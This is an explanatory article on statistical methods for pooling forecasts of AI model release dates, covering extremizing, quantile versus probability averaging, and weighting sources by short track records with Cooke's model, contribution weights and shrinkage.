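Suppose the three forecasts are 70%, 75% and 80%. The log-odds rule gives about 75%. But if one forecaster has seen a leak, another knows that outside testing has finished and the third has noticed a new cloud listing, someone who knew all three facts should be more than 75% confident.

Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast p away from 50%:

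extremized forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by the factor a. With a factor of 1.5, the average log-odds in the example rise from 1.11 to 1.67, and the forecast rises from 75% to 84%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%. The group has more of the evidence than each member does, so its average forecast is too cautious even if every member is well calibrated.

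Their other reason applies only to the mean. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so errors near the top of the scale mostly pull the mean down. Suppose the evidence justifies 90% and three people say 55%, 90% and 98.5%. The first and third are wrong by about the same amount in log-odds. The median and the log-odds rule both give 90%, but the mean is 81%.

### When everyone has seen the same leak

How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is then 2/3. If two forecasters saw that same flip, both say 2/3, and the pooled forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same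 coin and both landed heads, each still says 2/3, but the pooled forecast should be 4/5. A formula that uses only the two forecasts can't give the right answer in both cases.

In the second case, the right extremizing factor is 2. More generally, if n forecasters start from 50% and each has entirely separate evidence, the right factor for the log-odds rule is n. With a factor of 3, the forecasts of 70%, 75% and 80% would combine to 97%. If all three rely on the same leak, the factor should be 1 and the combined forecast should stay at about 75%. The 84% from a factor of 1.5 is a compromise between these, and it is too high if the forecasters have no evidence besides the leak.

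This happens easily with AI releases. If three forecasters had each given Gemini 3.5 Pro a 75% chance of launching on 17 July 2026 because of the same rumour, the pooled forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.56 when no launch came. Extremizing by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.70.

The formula can also push the forecast in the wrong direction when the event is unlikely to begin with. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends pushing the average away from the base rate instead of from 50%. Suppose the gamma model gives a 13% chance of a release within 30 days, and three people with separate evidence all say 30%. All three have found reasons to raise the forecast, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%. With a factor of 1.5, the usual formula lowers the average to 22%, while pushing away from the base rate raises it to 42%.

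Sometimes the average should be made less extreme. The Bayesian method in that paper did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. It was much more likely to do this when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

### What extremizing gained in experiments

Most of the evidence comes from forecasts of world politics. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a rule for combining forecasts in log-odds form, with one adjustable parameter. The rule was more accurate than several widely used ones when applied to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

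Baron and colleagues used the first year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Nearly 2,000 people forecast questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For 80 questions with two possible answers, Baron and colleagues searched for the factor that would have given the lowest Brier score:

| Forecasters | Pooling rule | Best factor | Reduction in Brier score |
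|---|---|---|---|
| Higher self-rated expertise | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Higher self-rated expertise | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits both of their reasons. The median needs less correction than the mean, and forecasts from people who consider themselves experts need less than other people's, presumably because self-described experts think they are missing less information. But the gains are somewhat overstated, since Baron and colleagues fitted the factors to the same questions they scored. The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* similarly objects that extremizing adds a number the analyst can choose freely.

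Extremizing helped much less in a later test, which used a factor taken from earlier years. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues first removed old forecasts and gave more weight to accurate forecasters. Extremizing by a factor of 2 then lowered the Brier score by another 3%.

No comparable experiment has estimated an extremizing factor for AI releases, and forecasters of these releases tend to read the same few leaks. A sensible default is therefore not to extremize unless the forecasters can name separate pieces of evidence.

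### Two ways to average dates

Combining forecasts of dates involves another choice. For example, one forecaster might expect a release around 15 March and another around 15 September, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 30 days.

Averaging probabilities means taking the mean of the two chances for each day. This gives two humps, one in March and one in September.

Another method is to average quantiles, the dates by which each forecaster's cumulative probability reaches a given level. The first forecaster reaches 10% on 5 February and the second on 8 August, so the pooled forecast reaches 10% halfway between, on 8 May. Repeating this for every level gives a distribution with a single peak around 15 June.

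| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 15 June | 15 June |
| Standard deviation | 97 days | 30 days |
| Release by 31 March | 35% | 0.6% |
| Release in June | 0.5% | 38% |
| No release by 30 September | 15% | 0.02% |

Averaging probabilities suits forecasters who disagree about what will happen. One forecaster might believe that the model has passed its safety tests, while another believes that the developer will have to retrain it. One of them is probably right, and both consider a June release almost impossible, but averaging their quantiles would give it a 38% probability.

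Averaging quantiles suits forecasters who agree about what has to happen but make different errors in estimating how long it will take. If two forecasters both expect a normal round of testing, but one expects it to be short and the other long, a date in between is reasonable. Such forecasts are usually much closer together. If their centres were only two weeks apart, the two methods would give standard deviations of 31 and 30 days, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

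*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) proves that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, and that the quantile average is always narrower. The quantile average also performed better on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) is much less favourable to quantile averaging. In 28 of the 49 expert judgement studies it analyses, a statistical test would reject the quantile average as inaccurate at the 5% level.

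The two results may differ because they concern different subjects. Economists who forecast next year's growth see mostly the same data, so much of their disagreement could be noise. Experts on less familiar questions may disagree about how things work, and averaging their quantiles then hides that disagreement. Release forecasts can differ for either reason, but a gap of six months probably means the forecasters disagree about what will happen.

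Quantile averaging also fails if a model might never come out. If one forecaster gives a 5% chance of cancellation and the other 15%, the second has no date for any quantile above 85%. The average then has no date above 85% either, which implies a 15% chance of cancellation. It is better to average the chances of cancellation separately, which gives 10%, and then average the dates assuming the model is released.

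### A base rate, a market price and an expert

When forecasts come from different kinds of sources, the main danger is counting the same information twice. Suppose a model based on past release dates gives a 30% chance of a release this month, the market price implies 50%, and an expert says 60%. The mean is 47%, but taking the mean is often wrong because the forecasts may rely on some of the same information.

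If the traders know the usual time between releases, and the expert started from the market price and adjusted it for a remark from an outside tester, then the expert's 60% already includes the information in the other two forecasts. Averaging all three would count the base rate three times and pull the forecast back towards 30%. The combined forecast should be 60%, assuming the expert has judged the remark correctly.

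If the expert has not seen the price, the forecaster can start from the base rate and add only what each source contributes beyond it:

pooled log-odds = base log-odds + w × (market log-odds − base log-odds) + w × (expert log-odds − base log-odds)

The weight w is 1 if the market and the expert have entirely separate evidence, and 0.5 if they have the same evidence.

| Evidence behind the market price and the expert's forecast | w | Pooled forecast |
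|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | 55% |
| Partly shared | 0.75 | 67% |
| Entirely separate | 1 | 78% |

The forecaster has to choose w by judgement, but can make this easier by asking the expert for a forecast and reasons before showing them the price. Any reason already in the news has probably affected the price. Forecasts from an AI that has read the price need the same care.

A market price doesn't always reflect the base rate. When the price differs from the base-rate model's forecast, as it did for Astra in August 2026, the traders may have information that the model doesn't include, or they may not have looked at the usual interval between releases. If it isn't clear which, a plain average of the two forecasts is a reasonable hedge. Over the five Astra deadlines, the average would have had a Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the model and 0.09 for the market.

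### Forecasts of different ages

An old forecast needs updating before it is combined with others. Anyone can do this without asking the forecaster, by ruling out the dates that have passed without a release and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

The correction accounts for the passing of time but not for news, so researchers also give older forecasts less weight. Baron and colleagues multiplied each forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day of its age, which leaves 3% after a week. Dana and colleagues kept only the newest 20% of forecasts on each question. They had an average of more than 300 forecasts per question, but someone with five would keep only one.

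The right cut-off also depends on the forecasters. For a later season of the same tournament, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used the newest 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams but the newest 73% from teams of the best forecasters, the shares that had worked best in earlier seasons.

A forecast's age in days can be misleading when a single piece of news makes earlier forecasts obsolete. On 29 September 2026, a two-day-old forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra was useless because OpenAI had cancelled the model the day before. A month-old forecast for a model with no news since might still be fine. When there are few forecasts, discarding those made before the last important event is probably better than applying a fixed discount for age.

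The newest price isn't always the best either. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) found that US election prices on the exchange Intrade became less efficient immediately after a new opinion poll, because many of the first people to trade were inexperienced. Prices improved over the following hours as more experienced traders arrived. After a leak about an AI model, it may therefore help to wait a few hours or use the day's average price.

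### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have compared ways of combining forecasts for more than fifty years, and the simple average often does better than methods that calculate the best weights from past data. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) discusses several explanations, most of which are based on the difficulty of estimating weights.

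In a hypothetical example, two people forecast release dates with independent errors whose standard deviations are 20 and 25 days. With the best weights, 61% on the more accurate forecaster and 39% on the other, the combined forecast's error has a standard deviation of 15.6 days. Equal weights give 16.0 days, so knowing the best weights would reduce it by less than half a day.

The forecaster doesn't know the best weights and has to estimate them. With errors from only five past releases, the estimated weights vary so much that the typical pooled error rises to about 16.9 days, worse than with equal weights. Estimated weights would need about 18 past releases to do as well as equal weights, but OpenAI launched only nine flagships between August 2025 and November 2026. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's explanation for this, which is that when the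 best weights are close to equal, the error from estimating them outweighs the gain from using them.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements, who found that methods for estimating the best weights may do worse than the simple average when every forecasting model is wrong in some way and the data suddenly change. This probably applies to AI releases, since both the AI models and their developers' habits keep changing.

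It can be hard to tell whether one set of weights is better than another. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) concludes that two combinations of the same forecasts differ meaningfully only if their weights are surprisingly different. With forecasts of 30%, 50% and 80%, for example, doubling the weight on the first lowers the mean from 53% to 47.5%. Even if 53% were exactly right, an analyst would need about 2,300 such questions to have an 80% chance of showing that it was better.

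Similar reasoning applies to forecasts that are probability distributions over dates. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which equal weights are the best choice for averaging whole distributions. One condition is that all the forecasters are expected to perform equally well. The paper calls this a plausible default when nobody knows who is better.

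### Where more complex methods have won

Political forecasting tournaments give a different result. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, some by trading in a market and others by stating probabilities in a poll. The market beat the simple average of the poll. But the poll beat the market when people worked in teams and the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and adjusted the combined forecast. The poll's advantage was largest in the early stages of long questions, which is encouraging for anyone who needs to forecast a model release months ahead.

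Dana and colleagues measured what each step added. They asked 535 traders to state their own probability every time they placed an order, so the same people provided both the market prices and the poll. The table shows the results for 113 questions, with the published Brier scores halved to match the scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated probabilities | 0.142 |
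| Newest 20% only | 0.125 |
| Also weighted, mainly by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| Also extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the full poll method | 0.105 |

Almost half of the improvement in the poll came from removing old forecasts. This partly explains why simple averages do worse here than in economics, where the forecasts being compared are usually about equally recent. Equal weights are a good default once stale forecasts have been removed.

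The full poll method scored better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The average of the two scored the same as the poll but beat the market price more consistently (p = 0.004). This is surprising because the traders could see the market's prices when they stated their probabilities, and in theory those prices should already have included what the traders knew. The result is a good reason to ask people for their forecasts even when a market exists.

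*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, offers an explanation for these differences. Simple averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling random errors, while markets and more complex methods also reduce shared bias and use more of the forecasters' information. If everyone wrongly expects Google to keep its stated launch date, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error.

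Choosing better forecasters can matter more than the method of combining their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues compared markets and team polls on 136 questions. Some groups were made up of people who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, and others were more than three times as large but less selective. The select groups had Brier scores about 21% lower, while the difference between markets and polls was small enough to be due to chance. A simple average of the select groups' forecasts had a Brier score 15% lower than the full combining method applied to the larger groups. But the tournament's organisers had up to three seasons of results to identify those people, far more than anyone has for forecasts of AI releases.

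## How much should a source's past accuracy count when few questions have resolved?

Someone who follows AI releases may have only ten resolved questions per source, and some of those may concern the same model. Weighting sources by such a record can easily make a forecast less accurate.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true average Brier scores of two sources differ by 0.05, and the difference on a single question varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n. For a gap of 0.05 to reach the usual 95% level,

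n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.05)² ≈ 61.

Even then, luck makes the measured gap smaller than the true one about half the time:

| Independent questions | Chance that the better source is ahead | Chance that its lead reaches the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 8% |
| 10 | 79% | 12% |
| 20 | 87% | 20% |
| 60 | 97% | 49% |
| 126 | Over 99% | 80% |

After ten resolved questions, someone who trusts whichever of two sources has the better record will pick the worse one about one time in five. With more sources, the best record becomes more misleading. If ten sources are equally good, the one with the best record after ten questions will on average score about 0.07 better than the group by luck alone.

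Measuring calibration takes even more data. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

All these numbers assume independent questions. Contracts on one model being released "by October" and "by November" resolve differently only if the release falls in November. A source that was right about the first was probably right about the second for the same reason. If there are m contracts per model and the score differences on them have a correlation of ρ, then

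effective questions = contracts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, a ladder of five deadlines counts as about 1.2 questions.

The release dates of different models can also share a cause, such as a safety scare that delays every developer. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimated this kind of dependence in three studies where experts had answered similar questions about several regions and periods. The studies' 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimate changed considerably with the assumptions.

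### One record, four sets of weights

Consider an invented record of ten releases by different developers. For each, a base-rate model, a market price and a reporter with an informant gave a probability that the AI model would be out within 30 days:

| Releases | Out within 30 days? | Base-rate model | Market | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 4 | No | 40% | 60% | 5% |
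| 2 | No | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Brier score | | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.100 |

The reporter leads the market by 0.05, but the 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.18 to 0.28. Four common schemes turn this record into quite different weights. The last column shows the pooled forecast if the three next give 40%, 50% and 80%:

| Scheme | Base-rate model | Market | Reporter | Next pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
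| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Cooke's classical model | 21% | 64% | 15% | 52% |
| Contribution weights | 0% | 30% | 70% | 71% |
| Exponential weights | 25% | 33% | 42% | 60% |
| Contribution weights, shrunk | 28% | 33% | 39% | 59% |

### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's method, which risk analysts have used for questions such as volcanic hazards, experts give ranges instead of probabilities for yes-or-no questions. They answer test questions whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, they give a median and two other values, which they think the true value has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. In the release example, these would be dates.

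The three values create four bins. Over ten releases, a calibrated source should have on average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 actual dates in them. The method compares these expected counts, eₖ, with the actual counts, nₖ:

T = 2 × Σ nₖ × ln(nₖ / eₖ)

The calibration score, C, is the chance that a calibrated source would have a T at least this large, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score, I, is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is proportional to C × I.

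| | Dates in the four bins | C | I | C × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate model | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Market | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Reporter | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The reporter had the best Brier score but gets the lowest weight here, because four of the ten dates fell outside the reporter's ranges when only one should have. The full method also drops every source below a calibration threshold, chosen to maximise the pool's C × I.

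Dependence between the questions distorts C, because one shared surprise can push many dates into the outer bins. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. A simple correction divides T by the ratio of the actual number of questions to the equivalent number of independent ones. If the ten releases were equivalent to only 6.7 independent ones, the reporter's C would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 and the weight from 15% to 27%.

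### The dispute over Cooke's evidence

Early on, Cooke and Goossens found that the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they measured success with the same formula that sets the weights, the product of calibration and information, and on the same questions.

Robert Clemen asked whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on new questions, which Cooke (2008) accepted as the most important issue in the debate. Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested them on the question he had left out. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they increased the number to 40.

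Cooke objects that testing his method by leaving out one question is biased against it. If an expert got that question badly wrong, leaving it out raises the expert's weight in predicting that question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 newer studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

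Testing on new questions answers the objection about reusing questions, but not the one about the measure. On the new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts scored about 75% as high on calibration as the equal-weighted ones and twice as high on information. They did better overall because their ranges were narrower, and that result depends on how Cooke's own index weighs narrowness against calibration. Someone forecasting serious incidents might reasonably prefer the equal-weighted forecasts because they were better calibrated.

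Calleo provides a partial check with a different score, which rewards experts for stating the quantiles they believe. In simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions, weights proportional to C × I had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. The full method with its threshold gained little or nothing, because it usually put nearly all the weight on one or two experts. But Calleo had made two or four of the eight experts in these panels miscalibrated, so the experts differed in ways that unequal weights could exploit.

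Panels of technical experts may include many who are poorly calibrated. In 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. Weighting sources by past performance makes more sense when some are this poorly calibrated than when all are reasonably good.

### Contribution weights

A source can have a good record simply because it agrees with everyone else. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much each person improves the group's average. On the Brier scale, the formula is

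contribution = pool's average score without the source − pool's average score with it.

Sources with a positive contribution get weights in proportion to it, and the others get no weight. In the invented record, the equal-weight pool scores 0.106. It would score 0.150 without the reporter, 0.125 without the market and 0.077 without the base-rate model, so their contributions are 0.044, 0.019 and −0.030. The market gets 30% of the weight, mostly because of the two releases where the reporter was wrong.

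This scheme also handles copies better. If a website repeats every forecast the reporter makes, the two together get 58% of the weight, down from 70% for the reporter alone, because the pool loses less when either one is removed. Under exponential weights, the share would rise from 42% to 59%.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events, using the 420 who had answered at least ten questions to calculate weights. The method beat both the simple average and weights based on each person's own scores. They got similar results with 53 quarters of economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank.

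Those results are encouraging for large groups with long records. In a small group, the contributions depend heavily on one or two questions. If the reporter had also given 5% for the two releases in the last row, the market's contribution would have been negative and its weight zero. Heisig, who studied the method in a master's thesis, also found that it only partly identified people by their individual expertise.

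### Exponential weights

Exponential weights use each source's total past loss, L, which here is the sum of its Brier scores:

weight ∝ exp(−η × L)

The learning rate, η, controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. At zero, all sources have equal weights, and at a very high value the pool follows the source with the lowest total loss. The three sources have total losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The reporter, which has the lowest, gets 42% of the weight with η = 0.5 and would get 67% with η = 2.

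The method is attractive because it guarantees that, with η = 0.5 and N sources, the pool's total Brier loss never exceeds the best source's by more than 2 × ln(N), however the questions resolve and however dependent they are. For three sources, that limit is 2.2. Over 200 questions, this is a harmless 0.011 per question. Over ten, it is 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.25 scored by always answering 50%, so the guarantee is of almost no use to someone with a short record.

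Experiments offer only indirect evidence on how much past accuracy should count. One of the crowd models in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) uses participants' rankings, but a court's docket supplies far more questions than AI releases do. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compared performance-based and equal weights for COVID-19 forecasts. Performance weights improved the pooled computer-model forecasts of deaths but not the pools that included human judgement, and they made little difference for cases. Some of these results depended on how missing forecasts were filled in.

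### Shrinking towards equal weights

Shrinkage mixes equal weights with any of the other schemes:

weight = (1 − s) × 1/N + s × performance weight, where s = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of independent resolved questions, and k is the value of n at which the record counts for half. For estimating skill, statistical theory sets k to the variance of a source's score on one question divided by the variance of true skill between sources. The same ratio is a reasonable approximation for setting weights.

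If the difference between two sources' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, each source accounts for a variance of about 0.02. If true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across sources, k is 0.02/0.0004, or 50. Ten questions then give s = 17%, which lowers the reporter's contribution weight from 70% to 39%. If the standard deviation across sources were 0.05 instead, k would be 8 and s would be 56%. Ten questions are too few to tell which is right, so choosing k is mostly a judgement about how much the sources differ.

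No set of trials comparable to Cooke's exists for this exact shrinkage rule, but the earlier example of two people forecasting release dates shows how it can help. Equal weights gave a pooled error of 16.0 days, and weights estimated from five releases raised it to 16.9 days. Moving only a quarter of the way from equal to estimated weights gives about 15.9 days, slightly better than equal weights.

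### When a good source turns bad

Suppose the reporter's informant works at an AI laboratory and leaves after 40 questions have resolved. Until then, the average Brier scores are 0.10 for the reporter, 0.15 for the market and 0.20 for the base-rate model. Afterwards, the reporter's average worsens to 0.30 and the others stay the same.

The reporter's total loss is 2.0 lower than the market's, but this lead now shrinks by 0.15 per question. Exponential weights therefore rank the reporter above the market for another 13 questions, whatever the learning rate. Two changes to the method make it react faster.

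Discounted losses multiply the old total by a factor d before adding each new loss:

new L = d × old L + latest loss

With d = 0.9, a question counts about half as much after seven more have resolved. The forgetting factors for incident rates use the same idea.

The fixed-share rule leaves the losses alone. After each update, it takes a fraction a of every source's weight and divides the total equally:

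new weight = (1 − a) × updated weight + a/N

No source can then fall below a/N, so one that improves can recover quickly, and no lead becomes too large to lose. The table compares the methods with η = 0.5:

| Method | Reporter's weight when the informant leaves | Questions until the market overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential weights | 67% | 14 |
| Fixed share, a = 5% | 48% | 6 |
| Discounted losses, d = 0.9 | 42% | 3 |

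The faster methods give the reporter less credit while the informant is still there. They would also lower the rating of a good source after a few unlucky questions.

If the reporter covers only OpenAI, which releases a flagship model every 56 days on average, even three questions take about five and a half months to resolve, and 14 would take more than two years. A forecaster who hears that the informant has left should return the reporter to the same weight as other sources, or a lower one, that day. But the forecaster has to know that the reporter's record depended on that one person.

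### Comparing sources that answered different questions

A source's raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions it answered. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven AI models' scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. The 0.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only seven models, but it is far smaller than the share attributed to the question.

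ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasters described earlier, adjusts for this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − γ + average γ

Here γ is the question's difficulty. For prediction-market questions, the main leaderboard uses the market price's Brier score as γ. For data-series questions, it estimates γ from how all the forecasters did.

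Suppose one source scores 0.05 on questions where the market scored 0.03, and another scores 0.20 on an equal number where the market scored 0.24. The average difficulty is 0.135, and adding each source's difference from the market gives adjusted scores of 0.155 and 0.095. The second source beat the market even though its raw score was four times worse than the first's.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the ForecastBench leaderboard, reports that the benchmark's operators tested several measures on simulated forecasters. The adjusted score's ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the raw score's.

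The adjustment isn't perfectly neutral, because it can make forecasters who choose questions where the market is unsure look better than they are. Dominus found that the average forecaster's error rose by only about 0.67 for each increase of 1 in the market's error on a question.

It also can't fully replace shared questions. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' forecasts in July 2024, and Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the comparison with newer AI systems "grows less reliable over time". Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, fewer than the 61 from the first calculation.

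Testing many sources also makes some look accurate by chance. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price they had been shown. Two seemed to beat it, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the price.

A small team can use the simpler adjustment in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast at the time. The market price on the same day would also work as the baseline. Subtracting a baseline removes some of the advantage of waiting, because a forecast made the day before a launch is compared with a price that is already near 100%.

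### Records that look better than they are

Sources can also improve their record by choosing which questions to answer and when. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that people can lower their Brier score just by selecting easier questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes giving forecasters who join late the group's median score for the days they missed, so that a late start brings no advantage. It then compares scores separately for each question and day.

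Social media accounts that post release rumours are harder to score because their wrong predictions may disappear. Suppose 100 accounts guess at random whether each of five models will launch on time, with a 50% chance of being right on each. There is a 96% chance that at least one account gets all five right, and people will remember that account. A forecaster who discovers a source through its successes should count only the predictions it makes from that day on.

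Vague predictions inflate a source's record even if the source deletes none of them. If a developer launches a flagship every 56 days on average and the chance of a launch is the same every day, "soon" will be right 22% of the time if it means within two weeks and 66% if a generous reader allows 60 days. The reader should turn the statement into a date and a probability before the outcome is known. If that isn't possible, the statement shouldn't count for or against the source. The rumour that Gemini 3.5 Pro would launch on 17 July 2026 was false, but it was specific enough to score.

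### A scheme for a small team

A team of a few people following several developers could proceed as follows:

1. Trace each forecast to its origin, and give all forecasts from the same origin one shared weight. This rests on the arithmetic of dependent evidence, though finding the origin may take guesswork.
2. Use equal weights until about 20 independent questions have resolved, counting all deadlines for one model as one question. The number comes from the earlier two-person example, where estimated weights needed about 18 releases to match equal ones. Five developers with a flagship every 56 days would supply 20 questions in about seven months, but OpenAI alone would take three years.
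3. Drop a source early only if its confident forecasts fail. If two of five independent 95% forecasts turn out wrong, a calibrated source would have had that much bad luck only 2% of the time. This test works with few questions because the claims are so strong, but a team that applies it to dozens of sources will also drop some good ones.
4. After 20 questions, score each source against the market price or group median of the same day, and calculate contribution or exponential weights. Shrink them with k = 50, so that the record counts for 29% after 20 questions and 55% after 60. The adjustment for difficulty has support from simulations, while k rests on an assumption about how much the sources differ.
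5. Discount old losses, and reset a source's weight when its access changes. The discount factor is a judgement, because a short record has too few changes to estimate it from.
6. Keep a written log. Each entry should have the date, the source and its origin, the exact question and resolution rule, the probability, the market price that day and the weight used. People should make the entry before the outcome is known and never delete one. Every other step depends on the log, since memory tends to keep the hits. The team should also record what the equal-weight forecast would have been, so that it can later check whether the weights helped.
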